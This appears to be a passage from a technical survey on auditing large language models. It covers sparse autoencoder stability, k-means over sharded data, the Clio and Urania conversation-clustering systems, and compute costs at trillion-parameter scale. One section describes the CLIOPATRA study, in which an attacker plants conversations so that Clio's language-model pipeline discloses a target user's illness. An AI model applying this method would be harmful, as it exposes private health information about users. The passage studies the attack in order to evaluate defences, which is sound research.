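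The individual directions rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the main subspace of the unstable latents in one SAE also accounted for most of the unstable latents in others. To show how this can happen, the researchers built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. A direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well. This resembles the rotation ambiguity of covariances, but it affects only part of the space. The researchers caution that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

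*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents this result as reconciling two earlier findings, that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features and that those features span similar spaces.

Stability also depends on the sparsity rule. Only 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs with the original penalty, but these SAEs explained 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the result. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

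The same recipe could replace averaging across shards, since it selects directions instead of blending them. But all the runs in the experiment used the same data. If each shard had different data, a concept that occurs in only one shard would look unstable and be discarded, even though an auditor might care most about such concepts.

### The same dictionary can give different codes

Two parties could agree on every dictionary direction and still disagree about which latents are active. Suppose a dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and two latents may be active at once. The activation $(3,1)$ is 3 times the first direction plus the second, but it is also $2\sqrt{2}$ times the third plus $\sqrt{2}$ times the fourth. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, and each uses two latents. Even a count of how often each latent is active, the simplest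 additive statistic of a finished SAE, therefore depends on which code the encoder produces.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They prove that this holds when the reconstruction error is small for almost every input, latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.

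Checking the last condition exactly would require comparing all pairs of inputs, so it is a pairwise statistic. Nelson and colleagues approximate it by taking the $2k$ largest latent activations for each input and measuring how far their directions are from perpendicular. This approximation is a sum over inputs, so shards that use the same SAE could compute it together.

The researchers changed the standard TopK design by allowing negative latent activations, penalizing directions that break the near-perpendicular condition, and replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one. On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, an ordinary TopK SAE shared 11% of its active latents between runs, while one with all three changes shared 99.7%.

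On real activations from Pythia-160M, the overlap was 40% for ordinary TopK, 63% with negative activations allowed, 53% with the penalty as well, and 38% with all three changes. The version with all three changes, which was nearly perfect on artificial data, was the least stable here, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the design can represent the right solution but the optimiser fails to find it.

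### Could additive statistics have found the stable part?

None of these studies tests whether PCA, which needs only one pass over the data to compute covariances, would have found the same structure as the SAE. If it would, much of the SAE's long training might be unnecessary when a subspace is reproducible but the directions within it are not.

PCA probably could not have found most of the roughly 8,500 stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, because it gives at most 768 directions, one per dimension. Selecting the active latents must have used information beyond the covariance to tell so many directions apart.

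The case for PCA is stronger for the unstable latents, because only their subspace is reproducible. But that subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full width, and nobody has compared it with the leading principal components.

One could settle this by training SAEs from several starting points on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Directions or subspaces that recur across those runs can arise from the covariance alone, so any that recur only on the real activations reflect further structure.

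After an analyst has used an SAE to learn what to look for, additive statistics may still recover many stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that explanations of stable latents often mention phrases and grammatical roles. Once the analyst has a label for such a concept, they can compute a direction for it as a difference of mean activations, in one pass over any number of shards.

### What SAEs are worth

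Whether the long training is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They think the case for SAEs is strongest in exploration, where a reusable vocabulary of fine-grained features can help with many questions that nobody specified in advance. Barez and colleagues likewise write that researchers designed SAEs for open-ended discovery.

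When the target concept is known, simpler methods often do better than SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A difference of means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents, though the two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In classification, SAE features beat some simple baselines, but their advantage shrank against stronger baselines on the raw activations. Both surveys recommend considering supervised methods such as probes for known concepts. Differences of means and least-squares probes need only sums from one pass over the data, so an auditor who knows what to look for can often avoid repeated rounds.

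SAE latents can also miss cases of the concept they seem to represent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a latent for that word activates instead. An auditor who used the first latent as a detector would get false negatives.

Researchers disagree about how much instability matters. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some applications, because two different accounts of a model's mechanism can't both be correct. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activation space, among possible others. Stability doesn't seem to affect usefulness much in the tests available. The overlap in active latents ranged from 38 to 63% across Nelson and colleagues' four designs, but all four scored about 91% when probes used a few latents to detect known concepts. Stability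 also doesn't show that an interpretation is right, since a feature can recur in every run and still be mislabeled, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note.

An audit finding such as "no latent for deception exists" could depend on the random starting weights. Repeating the training with several seeds would make the finding more credible, but it would multiply the number of rounds.

### Decomposing the weights instead

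Parameter decomposition, a newer alternative, also needs repeated sums, but it splits the model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey decomposed a language model with 67 million weights into rank-one matrices, each the product of a column and a row. A second network learns to predict which parts matter for each token. Removing any combination of the unimportant parts should barely change the model's output, even if an adversarial search chose the combination to do the most damage.

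The parts and the second network train together on a loss with five terms, so both belong to the shared state. One term penalises parts that are active often, and the penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency. Shards would therefore need the pooled frequency to compute their gradients, much as they need a common cut-off for BatchTopK. Each step also takes more compute than in SAE training, because the language model has to run several times with different parts removed, while SAE training can use stored activations.

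## Clustering, with and without formal privacy

Clustering sorts examples into groups without using labels, so an auditor can apply it before knowing what to look for. Like SAE training, the most common algorithm, k-means, needs repeated sums, but its shared state is only a list of cluster centres. AI companies run it on summaries of user conversations to learn how people use and misuse their models. The results can expose the people who wrote those conversations, and researchers disagree about whether practical safeguards are enough to prevent this.

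### k-means as rounds of counts and sums

K-means looks for a set $C$ of $k$ centres that minimises the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

$$\mathrm{cost}(X, C) = \sum_{x \in X} \min_{c \in C} \|x - c\|^2.$$

Lloyd's algorithm, the standard method, starts from $k$ trial centres. In each round, the shards return the count and vector sum of the points nearest each centre. The server adds these up across shards and divides each centre's total sum by its total count to get the new centre.

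Suppose shard A holds the numbers 0 and 1, shard B holds 10 and 11, and we want $k = 2$ clusters. If each shard clusters its own data, A's centres are 0 and 1, and B's are 10 and 11. Averaging them in order gives 5 and 6, and the squared distances from the points to their nearest centres sum to 82. The best joint centres are 0.5 and 10.5, which reduce that sum to 1. Matching the centres differently doesn't help, because the shards' clusters don't correspond to each other. Pairing 0 with 11 and 1 with 10 gives 5.5 twice.

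Summed rounds starting from centres 0 and 1 reach the right answer in two steps:

| Round | Centres sent out | Shard A's counts and sums | Shard B's counts and sums | New centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | Counts 1, 1; sums 0, 1 | Counts 0, 2; sums 0, 21 | 0 and 7.33 |
| 2 | 0 and 7.33 | Counts 2, 0; sums 1, 0 | Counts 0, 2; sums 0, 21 | 0.5 and 10.5 |

A third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

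Lloyd's algorithm never increases the sum of squared distances from points to their centres, but it can stop before reaching the minimum. Suppose the data are the four corners of a long rectangle, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(10,0)$ and $(10,1)$. Starting from the centres $(5,0)$ and $(5,1)$, the algorithm groups each left corner with the right corner at the same height and stops with a sum of 100. Grouping the two left corners together and the two right corners together would give the minimum, 1. Two analysts who start from different centres can therefore get different clusters from the same data.

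### Coresets

There is also a way to cluster in one round. In the example, the server could have treated the four local centres as data points and clustered them again, which gives 0.5 and 10.5. This works because each local centre happens to be a data point. A coreset extends the idea to larger shards. It is a small weighted sample $S$ that satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{cost}(X,C) \le \mathrm{cost}(S,C) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{cost}(X,C)$$

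for every set $C$ of $k$ centres, where each point's contribution to $\mathrm{cost}(S,C)$ is multiplied by its weight. Because the guarantee covers every possible $C$, the server can run k-means on the coreset alone and get centres that are nearly as good for the full data.

The clustering objective is a sum over points, so the union of two shards' coresets is a coreset for their combined data with the same $\varepsilon$. But the union is larger than either coreset, and shrinking it adds error.

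A uniform random sample doesn't give this guarantee. Suppose 999,999 points are at 0 and one is at 1,000. With a single centre at 0, the point at 1,000 accounts for all the clustering error. Any sample without it has zero error, and a uniform sample of 1,000 points misses it 99.9% of the time. A coreset has to include it, with a weight of about 1.

A coreset can still lose a rare group that lies close to a common one. If a million points have an average squared distance of 1 from their centre, ten unusual points at the same distance contribute a hundred-thousandth of the total squared distance, so leaving them out barely changes the total.

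Phillips gives a coreset size of order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ for data in $d$ dimensions, regardless of the number of points. With $d = 768$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, this is 77 million points, so the bound doesn't help with a dataset of a million conversations. This upper bound dates from 2011, and smaller coresets may well be enough. A coreset also consists of individual data points, which a party with private data may want to withhold from the server. Summed rounds reveal only totals, and with 10,000 clusters in 768 dimensions each shard sends about 31 megabytes per round.

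### Single linkage

Other clustering methods depend on distances between individual points. Single-linkage clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. It stops when the smallest distance between any two clusters exceeds a chosen cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 1.5, shard A holds 0, 2 and 4, and shard B holds 1, 3 and 5. Clustering each shard separately leaves its three points unconnected, because neighbouring points are 2 apart. When the shards are combined, neighbouring points are only 1 apart, so all six form a single cluster. Counts and sums from each shard don't show this. Finding it requires comparing points across shards, and two shards with half a million points each have $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ cross-shard pairs.

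Removing the point 3 from the chain $\{0,1,2,3,4,5\}$ splits it into $\{0,1,2\}$ and $\{4,5\}$. When one example can determine whether two groups are separate, it is hard to publish the groups without revealing whether that example was in the data. In k-means with fixed assignments, however, removing one point from a cluster of 10,000 moves the centre by only about a ten-thousandth of the point's distance from it.

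### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built around k-means to study conversations with its Claude models. Staff can use it to look for patterns without reading the conversations.

First, a small language model summarizes each conversation by answering a set of questions, such as what the user asked for. It is prompted to leave out names, locations and other identifying details. Each summary depends on only one conversation, so this step could run separately on each shard. It accounts for about $45 of the estimated $49 cost of processing 100,000 conversations.

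An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors. The question determines which conversations are grouped together, since a question about the user's task and one about prompting style produce different summaries. Tamkin and colleagues don't disclose the values of $k$, because someone running many accounts could use them to keep coordinated activity too small to form its own cluster.

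A larger model names each cluster and writes a two-sentence description. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. Both lists could be assembled across shards using the merging rules for random samples and nearest neighbours.

Finally, Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and prompts a language model to propose broader categories. The model then removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. This is a finishing step because it needs only the cluster descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues also tried agglomerative methods, which include single linkage, but got worse results.

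Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The summary prompt and the cluster-naming prompt both include instructions to leave out private information. Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a language model removes any remaining cluster whose description contains private information. If the data were sharded, adding the shards' account counts to check the threshold would count an account twice when its conversations were on two shards. Keeping each account's conversations on one shard would avoid this.

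### How accurate Clio is

To test the pipeline, the researchers generated 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio formed detailed clusters without help and assigned each one to a known topic. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy was lower, at 84%, partly because the language model responded evasively to such material.

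People also checked the individual steps on real data. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

In the privacy test, another language model rated text from 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. This rater was 98% accurate on a test set of 1,237 examples, but many of the private details in that set had been inserted for the test rather than leaked by Clio.

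These accuracy figures apply to conversation topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about the model's behaviour or users' emotions, which the original study didn't validate. An auditor of model behaviour would therefore need to run new tests.

### Finding misuse

Clio can detect misuse that is invisible in a single conversation. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to generate spam, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Simple text matching would have missed several of these cases because the wording varied.

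Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. For each cluster, Anthropic compared the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged with the average level of concern that Claude assigned. The two had a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

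When Anthropic uses Clio for this safety work, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove a behaviour is absent.

### Opening the system to outside researchers

Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations and received only cluster descriptions and totals. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

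The researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they had little chance of noticing when a badly worded question produced misleading clusters. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there failed on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic also withheld or edited less than 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly those that described how users got around its safeguards.

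Anthropic advises researchers not to treat cluster sizes as measurements. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, and the prompts favour cluster names that describe harm, so a cluster can sound worse than its typical conversation. If researchers ask the model for a problem in every conversation, it will find one. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories. The total for a fixed category is an additive statistic, so it doesn't depend on the k-means cluster boundaries.

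Additivity can also undermine the size threshold. If a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70 show low frustration and 29 medium, a reader can work out by subtraction that the remaining one shows high frustration. Anthropic considers this a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

### What leaks from cluster summaries

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measures how often cluster summaries repeat private text. It has 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. Each conversation had a 60% chance of containing a canary, a made-up string such as an email address, phone number or distinctive phrase. The pipeline clusters the conversations with k-means, summarises the clusters and searches the summaries for exact copies of the canaries.

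When the summaries quoted example conversations, canaries leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of 1,835 canaries leaked, but a single leak is enough to expose someone. After Mehta dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed strings that looked like contact details or canaries, no canaries leaked.

Mehta's result doesn't show how often a system like Clio leaks. Mehta deliberately chose a summariser that copies text, whereas Clio's prompts forbid identifying details. The redaction rules were written to match strings like the planted ones, so their success is only weak evidence of how they would handle other identifying information, and the benchmark can't detect paraphrased secrets. Mehta also applied redaction and the size threshold together, so the result doesn't show whether the threshold was needed.

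The threshold reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a drop of 41%, but the number of canaries in published clusters fell by only 7%. Since canaries were planted at random, the dropped clusters probably held about 7% of the conversations. Most users' conversations were still represented, but many less common topics disappeared from the published set.

### Urania: the same task with noisy sums

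Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be hard to give Clio a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, because its output is free text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found a way to do it in *URANIA*. Their system, built at Google, adds noise to every total it takes from the conversations, and the model that writes the cluster summaries never receives the conversations.

Urania starts with summaries and embeddings, as Clio does. It then finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means. Private clustering is possible because k-means depends on the data through counts and sums, and noise of a fixed size hardly affects the mean of 10,000 points, though it can move the mean of five points a long way.

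Next, Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. It then prompts a language model to turn these keywords into a topic name and a short description.

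The keyword list can itself reveal private information, so Liu and colleagues also built some versions of it with differential privacy and others from public conversations.

The privacy parameter for the whole system is the sum of three parts:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{clustering}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}}.$$

Adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The keyword counts use $\varepsilon_{\text{keywords}}$ only once, however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to one cluster. Writing the descriptions uses no additional $\varepsilon$ because it relies only on keywords that are already protected, so the guarantee holds even if the language model ignores its instructions.

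It covers one conversation, not one person. For someone with ten conversations in the dataset, the effective $\varepsilon$ can be ten times as large.

### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that has no formal privacy, using a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the simplified version's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

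| $\varepsilon$ for clustering | $\varepsilon$ for keywords | Total $\varepsilon$ | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

A total of 5 allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 150, and a total of 17 allows a factor of 24 million. So the setting that keeps most of the topics has a very weak formal guarantee.

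Much of the loss came from the clustering. The number of final clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues explain that the private algorithm produced fewer usable centres as the noise increased and placed some so badly that no conversation was assigned to them. A better private clustering algorithm might therefore recover some of the lost topics.

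The keyword step also works against small clusters. At the strongest setting, the noise added to each keyword count is typically about 5, and the largest of 200 such errors is usually above 20. A keyword that describes ten conversations can therefore end up with a lower noisy count than one that describes none.

When a language model compared Urania's summary of a conversation with the non-private system's, it chose Urania's 62 to 70% of the time. But when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so this preference means little. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system filed the conversation under Russian language support, but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

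### Are layered safeguards enough?

Clio's defenders argue that its layers work in combination, each catching some of what the others miss. Critics reply that an attacker may be able to defeat several layers at once. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio. They added synthetic medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from WildChat and simulated an attacker who plants conversations to make the system disclose a particular user's illness.

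An attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom identified the target's illness in 39% of cases when Claude models ran the pipeline, compared with 22% for an informed guess. A more cautious version of the attack answered in only 17% of cases but was always right. The attack became harder with more data. Among 100,000 conversations, it succeeded for 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 successful disclosures the researchers gave it.

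The minimum cluster size offers little protection here, because planted conversations count towards it just like real ones.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack impractical against the real system. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the study runs, and enough of them would have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic. Staff also review every cluster before release, which the local copy did not include. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send huge numbers of conversations to Claude.

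Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a group at Imperial College London. In two weeks, the group could not identify any user from the pilot's clusters, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster in response. The auditors worked from clusters Anthropic had already produced and could not plant conversations beforehand, so their result is consistent with the attack. The audit is good evidence that ordinary releases don't expose people, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do.

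Annamalai and colleagues also ran the cautious attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models, 48% of the attack's answers were correct at $\varepsilon = 25$ and 65% at $\varepsilon = 50$, compared with 100% against Clio. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at these values, but the noise still made the answers much less reliable. The researchers conclude that differential privacy is more promising than automated privacy checks, but they accept that the loss of quality is an obstacle to using it.

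### Small clusters and rare behaviour

Both approaches hide rare behaviour, which may be what an auditor most needs to find. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a new kind of misuse, and the system publishes only clusters of at least 50 conversations. The auditor then needs a sample of about 50 million conversations, which would cost roughly $24,000 at Clio's estimated rate. K-means would also need about a million clusters to keep the average cluster size at 50.

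With fewer clusters, the 50 conversations would probably end up inside a larger group. If that group has 5,000 members, there is about a 60% chance that the 50 random summaries used to name it include none from these conversations. The cluster's name would then not reflect them. Turning off the size threshold, as Anthropic does for its own safety work, would not fix this.

Urania has the same difficulty, made worse by the noise it adds. Its fixed keyword list may also lack a word for a new kind of misuse, particularly if the list comes from public data or keeps only words that appear in many conversations. Reducing the noise would help with small clusters but weaken the privacy guarantee, which limits what anyone can learn from a few conversations.

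The conflict is much milder when the auditor can describe the behaviour in advance. A language model can then check each conversation against a fixed question, and the shards can add up the matches. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, similarly sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. This approach is less likely to leak private details than free-text summaries are, but it can't reveal a category that nobody thought to include.

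A total of this kind also needs little noise. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise would typically change a count of 50 matches by about 1. The classifier's mistakes would matter far more, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add 50,000 false matches among 50 million conversations.

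## Storage, passes and synchronisation at a trillion parameters

The main computing demands of studying a very large model are running it on text, storing the activations, making extra passes over the data, and synchronising machines. Additivity doesn't reduce the first, because every method needs the activations, but it does reduce the other three. The analyst can discard each activation after adding it to a total, needs only one pass, and combines the machines' totals once, at the end.

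### A run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* (2025), a reference page for the model, lists 61 layers, a width of 7,168, and 384 experts, of which 8 process each token. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1.04 trillion and 32.6 billion for Kimi K2. Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter, or $6.5 \times 10^{10}$ per token, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

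In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which describes collecting activations from one layer of this model for 3 billion tokens to train an SAE. One machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second, so the job takes about six hours on ten machines. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive speed, it would take almost a year. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

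Goodfire reached this speed by modifying an inference server, the software that serves a model to many users at once. It also ran the model only on existing text, so the GPUs could process all the tokens of a prompt together. Generating text is much slower, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Any analysis of the model's own reasoning requires generating that reasoning first.

### Why activations are hard to capture

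Inference servers rearrange text to keep the GPUs busy. They merge tokens from unrelated requests into one long batch and split long prompts into chunks processed separately. Goodfire therefore had to record which request and position each activation came from in order to reassemble the sequences. Waiting for every activation to reach the disk would also have stalled the model, so Goodfire copied the activations into a buffer in GPU memory, and separate processes then moved, sorted, compressed and saved them while the model kept running.

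A second-moment total would avoid most of this work. If the rows of $X$ are the activations in a merged batch, the GPU can compute $X^\top X$ and add it to a running total. The total doesn't depend on the order of the rows or which requests they came from, and nothing has to leave the GPU until the end. Token positions are still needed if the analyst wants to skip the first tokens of each document, whose very large activations can dominate a covariance. The first row of a chunk may be the 5,000th token of a document, so dropping the first rows of every chunk would remove the wrong tokens.

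### Sharding the model and sharding the data

Engineers shard models as well as data. Even at four bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, and Goodfire split the model across all eight GPUs in a machine. Each GPU holds a slice of the weights and computes part of every token's activation. The GPUs have to combine these parts within each layer.

Second-moment totals can be summed across shards of the data but not across shards of the model. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 3, and two GPUs hold the partial results 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 5, but the correct square is 9. The sum leaves out the cross term, $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$. Goodfire avoided the problem by capturing activations after the GPUs had combined their results.

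At that point every GPU has a full copy, so a careless analyst could count each token eight times. The covariance would still be correct, but the sample would appear eight times larger than it was, and the estimated error would be too small by a factor of about 2.8.

The GPUs that share one copy of the model exchange partial results in every layer, whatever the analysis. Additivity removes only the need for synchronisation between separate copies.

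### A covariance at the same layer

At a width of 7,168, one layer's second-moment matrix has 51 million entries and takes up 0.2 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, about 160,000 times less than the layer's saved activations. Updating it takes about $10^8$ operations per token, or 0.16% of the forward pass. For all 61 layers, the matrices would take up 12.5 gigabytes and updating them would add about 10% to the computation in the forward pass. The saved activations would take up about 2 petabytes.

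A 32-bit floating-point number is precise enough for the final average but not for a total that grows one token at a time. Once the total reaches 16.8 million, adding 1 leaves it unchanged. If the squares of a coordinate average about 1, their total would stop growing properly less than 1% of the way through the 3 billion tokens. The analyst can prevent this by keeping the totals in 64-bit numbers, which takes 0.4 gigabytes.

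The covariance may take an even smaller share of the compute in larger models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, so it takes about 3.2 times as many operations per token as Kimi K2. The compute needed for a covariance depends only on the model's width, which would have to be about 1.8 times that of Kimi K2 for the covariance to remain the same share of the forward pass.

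### An SAE at the same layer

The largest SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, have 131,072 latents. An SAE with that many latents would have 1.9 billion weights at Kimi K2's width. Ordinary training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is 17% of the compute in Kimi K2's forward pass.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reduced this compute in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* by skipping calculations for inactive latents. Only the encoder's forward step still has to cover the whole dictionary, because it determines which latents are active. At best, this cuts training compute to a sixth, or about 3% of the compute for the model's forward pass. Running the model then accounts for most of the total, so training an SAE of this size takes only slightly more compute than calculating a covariance on the same text.

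The gap widens with more layers and larger dictionaries. Even with the savings, training such an SAE on all 61 layers would take about 1.8 times the compute of the forward pass, compared with 10% for the covariances. At about 4.5 million latents, the encoder's forward step would take as much compute as running Kimi K2.

Synchronisation is a bigger difference. The SAE's gradient is 7.5 gigabytes. Ten machines producing activations at Goodfire's speed and training in batches of 4,096 tokens would complete 34 batches per second, so each machine would have to send about 260 gigabytes of gradients per second. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, which would reduce this to about 8 gigabytes per second. In their tests on GPT-2 small, batch size had little effect on the final loss when they tuned the other settings properly.

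A fast network inside a data centre can carry that much traffic. Over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, sending the gradients for 3 billion tokens would take 16 days, even with the larger batches, while sending the second-moment matrix would take less than two seconds.

Engineers can send activations between GPUs instead of gradients. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) put a full copy of the language model on each GPU but split the SAE's weights across GPUs. Every GPU then received the whole batch of activations and updated its own part of the SAE. For a batch of 131,072 tokens at Kimi K2's width, the activations are 1.9 gigabytes, a quarter of the gradient's size. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) similarly split its multi-layer dictionaries across many devices and kept data sharding to a minimum, because adding up gradients required a lot of communication.

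Splitting a TopK SAE requires another exchange, because its active latents are the strongest in the whole dictionary. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE into 512 parts, had each part send a short list of its strongest latents, and merged the lists. This works well when one organisation owns all the data, but it wouldn't suit parties who need to keep their activations private.

### Streaming or storing

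SAEs can be trained without saving activations. He et al. trained 256 SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model by generating activations as they needed them. This saves storage, because a token of text takes up 2 bytes and its activation takes up 8 kilobytes. Their system fills a buffer with activations, shuffles them, trains on them until half are used, and refills the buffer. Shuffling isn't needed to compute a covariance, but it matters for SAE training because activations from the same document tend to be similar, and a batch from a few documents would give a less varied gradient.

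With this method, training an SAE on a model of that size takes only a single GPU. He and colleagues estimate that saving the activations first would have required about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk read speed of at least 500 megabytes per second.

Streaming requires running the language model again for each later SAE. For Kimi K2 Thinking, repeating Goodfire's run would take about 480 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs \$3 and storing a terabyte for a month costs \$20, a repeat would cost about \$1,440, while storage would cost \$660 a month. At those prices, saving the activations would make sense for someone who plans to train several SAEs over a few weeks. Training them all at once on one stream would avoid both the storage and the repeated runs, if the GPUs have enough memory.

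Google DeepMind saved activations on a much larger scale. The first Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, involved saving about 20 pebibytes of activations and used 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, it stored about 110 petabytes of data (Google DeepMind, 2025). Storage on this scale is practical for a large company that trains many dictionaries on the same activations, but few outside auditors could afford it.

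### The largest dictionaries

The published SAEs with the most latents date from 2024. Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, though Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead. They trained it on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens but didn't have enough compute to continue until the loss stopped improving. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

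More recent public releases cover more layers and models but have smaller dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs with up to a million latents, for models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of its seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per SAE. Goodfire trained its SAE on a far larger model but doesn't give the number of latents. AI companies may have bigger unpublished dictionaries. Anthropic says in a job advertisement that training dictionaries is much like pretraining a language model and runs across thousands of chips.

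Researchers have trained very large dictionaries, but because the training needs repeated sums, they have depended on large numbers of closely connected chips. Covariances can be computed without them.

### How much text is enough

An analyst can also save compute by running the model on less text. The error of an average over $n$ independent examples shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 times as much text makes the average only ten times more accurate. For a covariance of Gaussian data with width $d$, the relative error in the worst direction is about $2\sqrt{d/n}$. At Kimi K2's width, this error is 17% for a million tokens and 1.7% for 100 million. Ten machines at Goodfire's speed could process 100 million tokens in 12 minutes.

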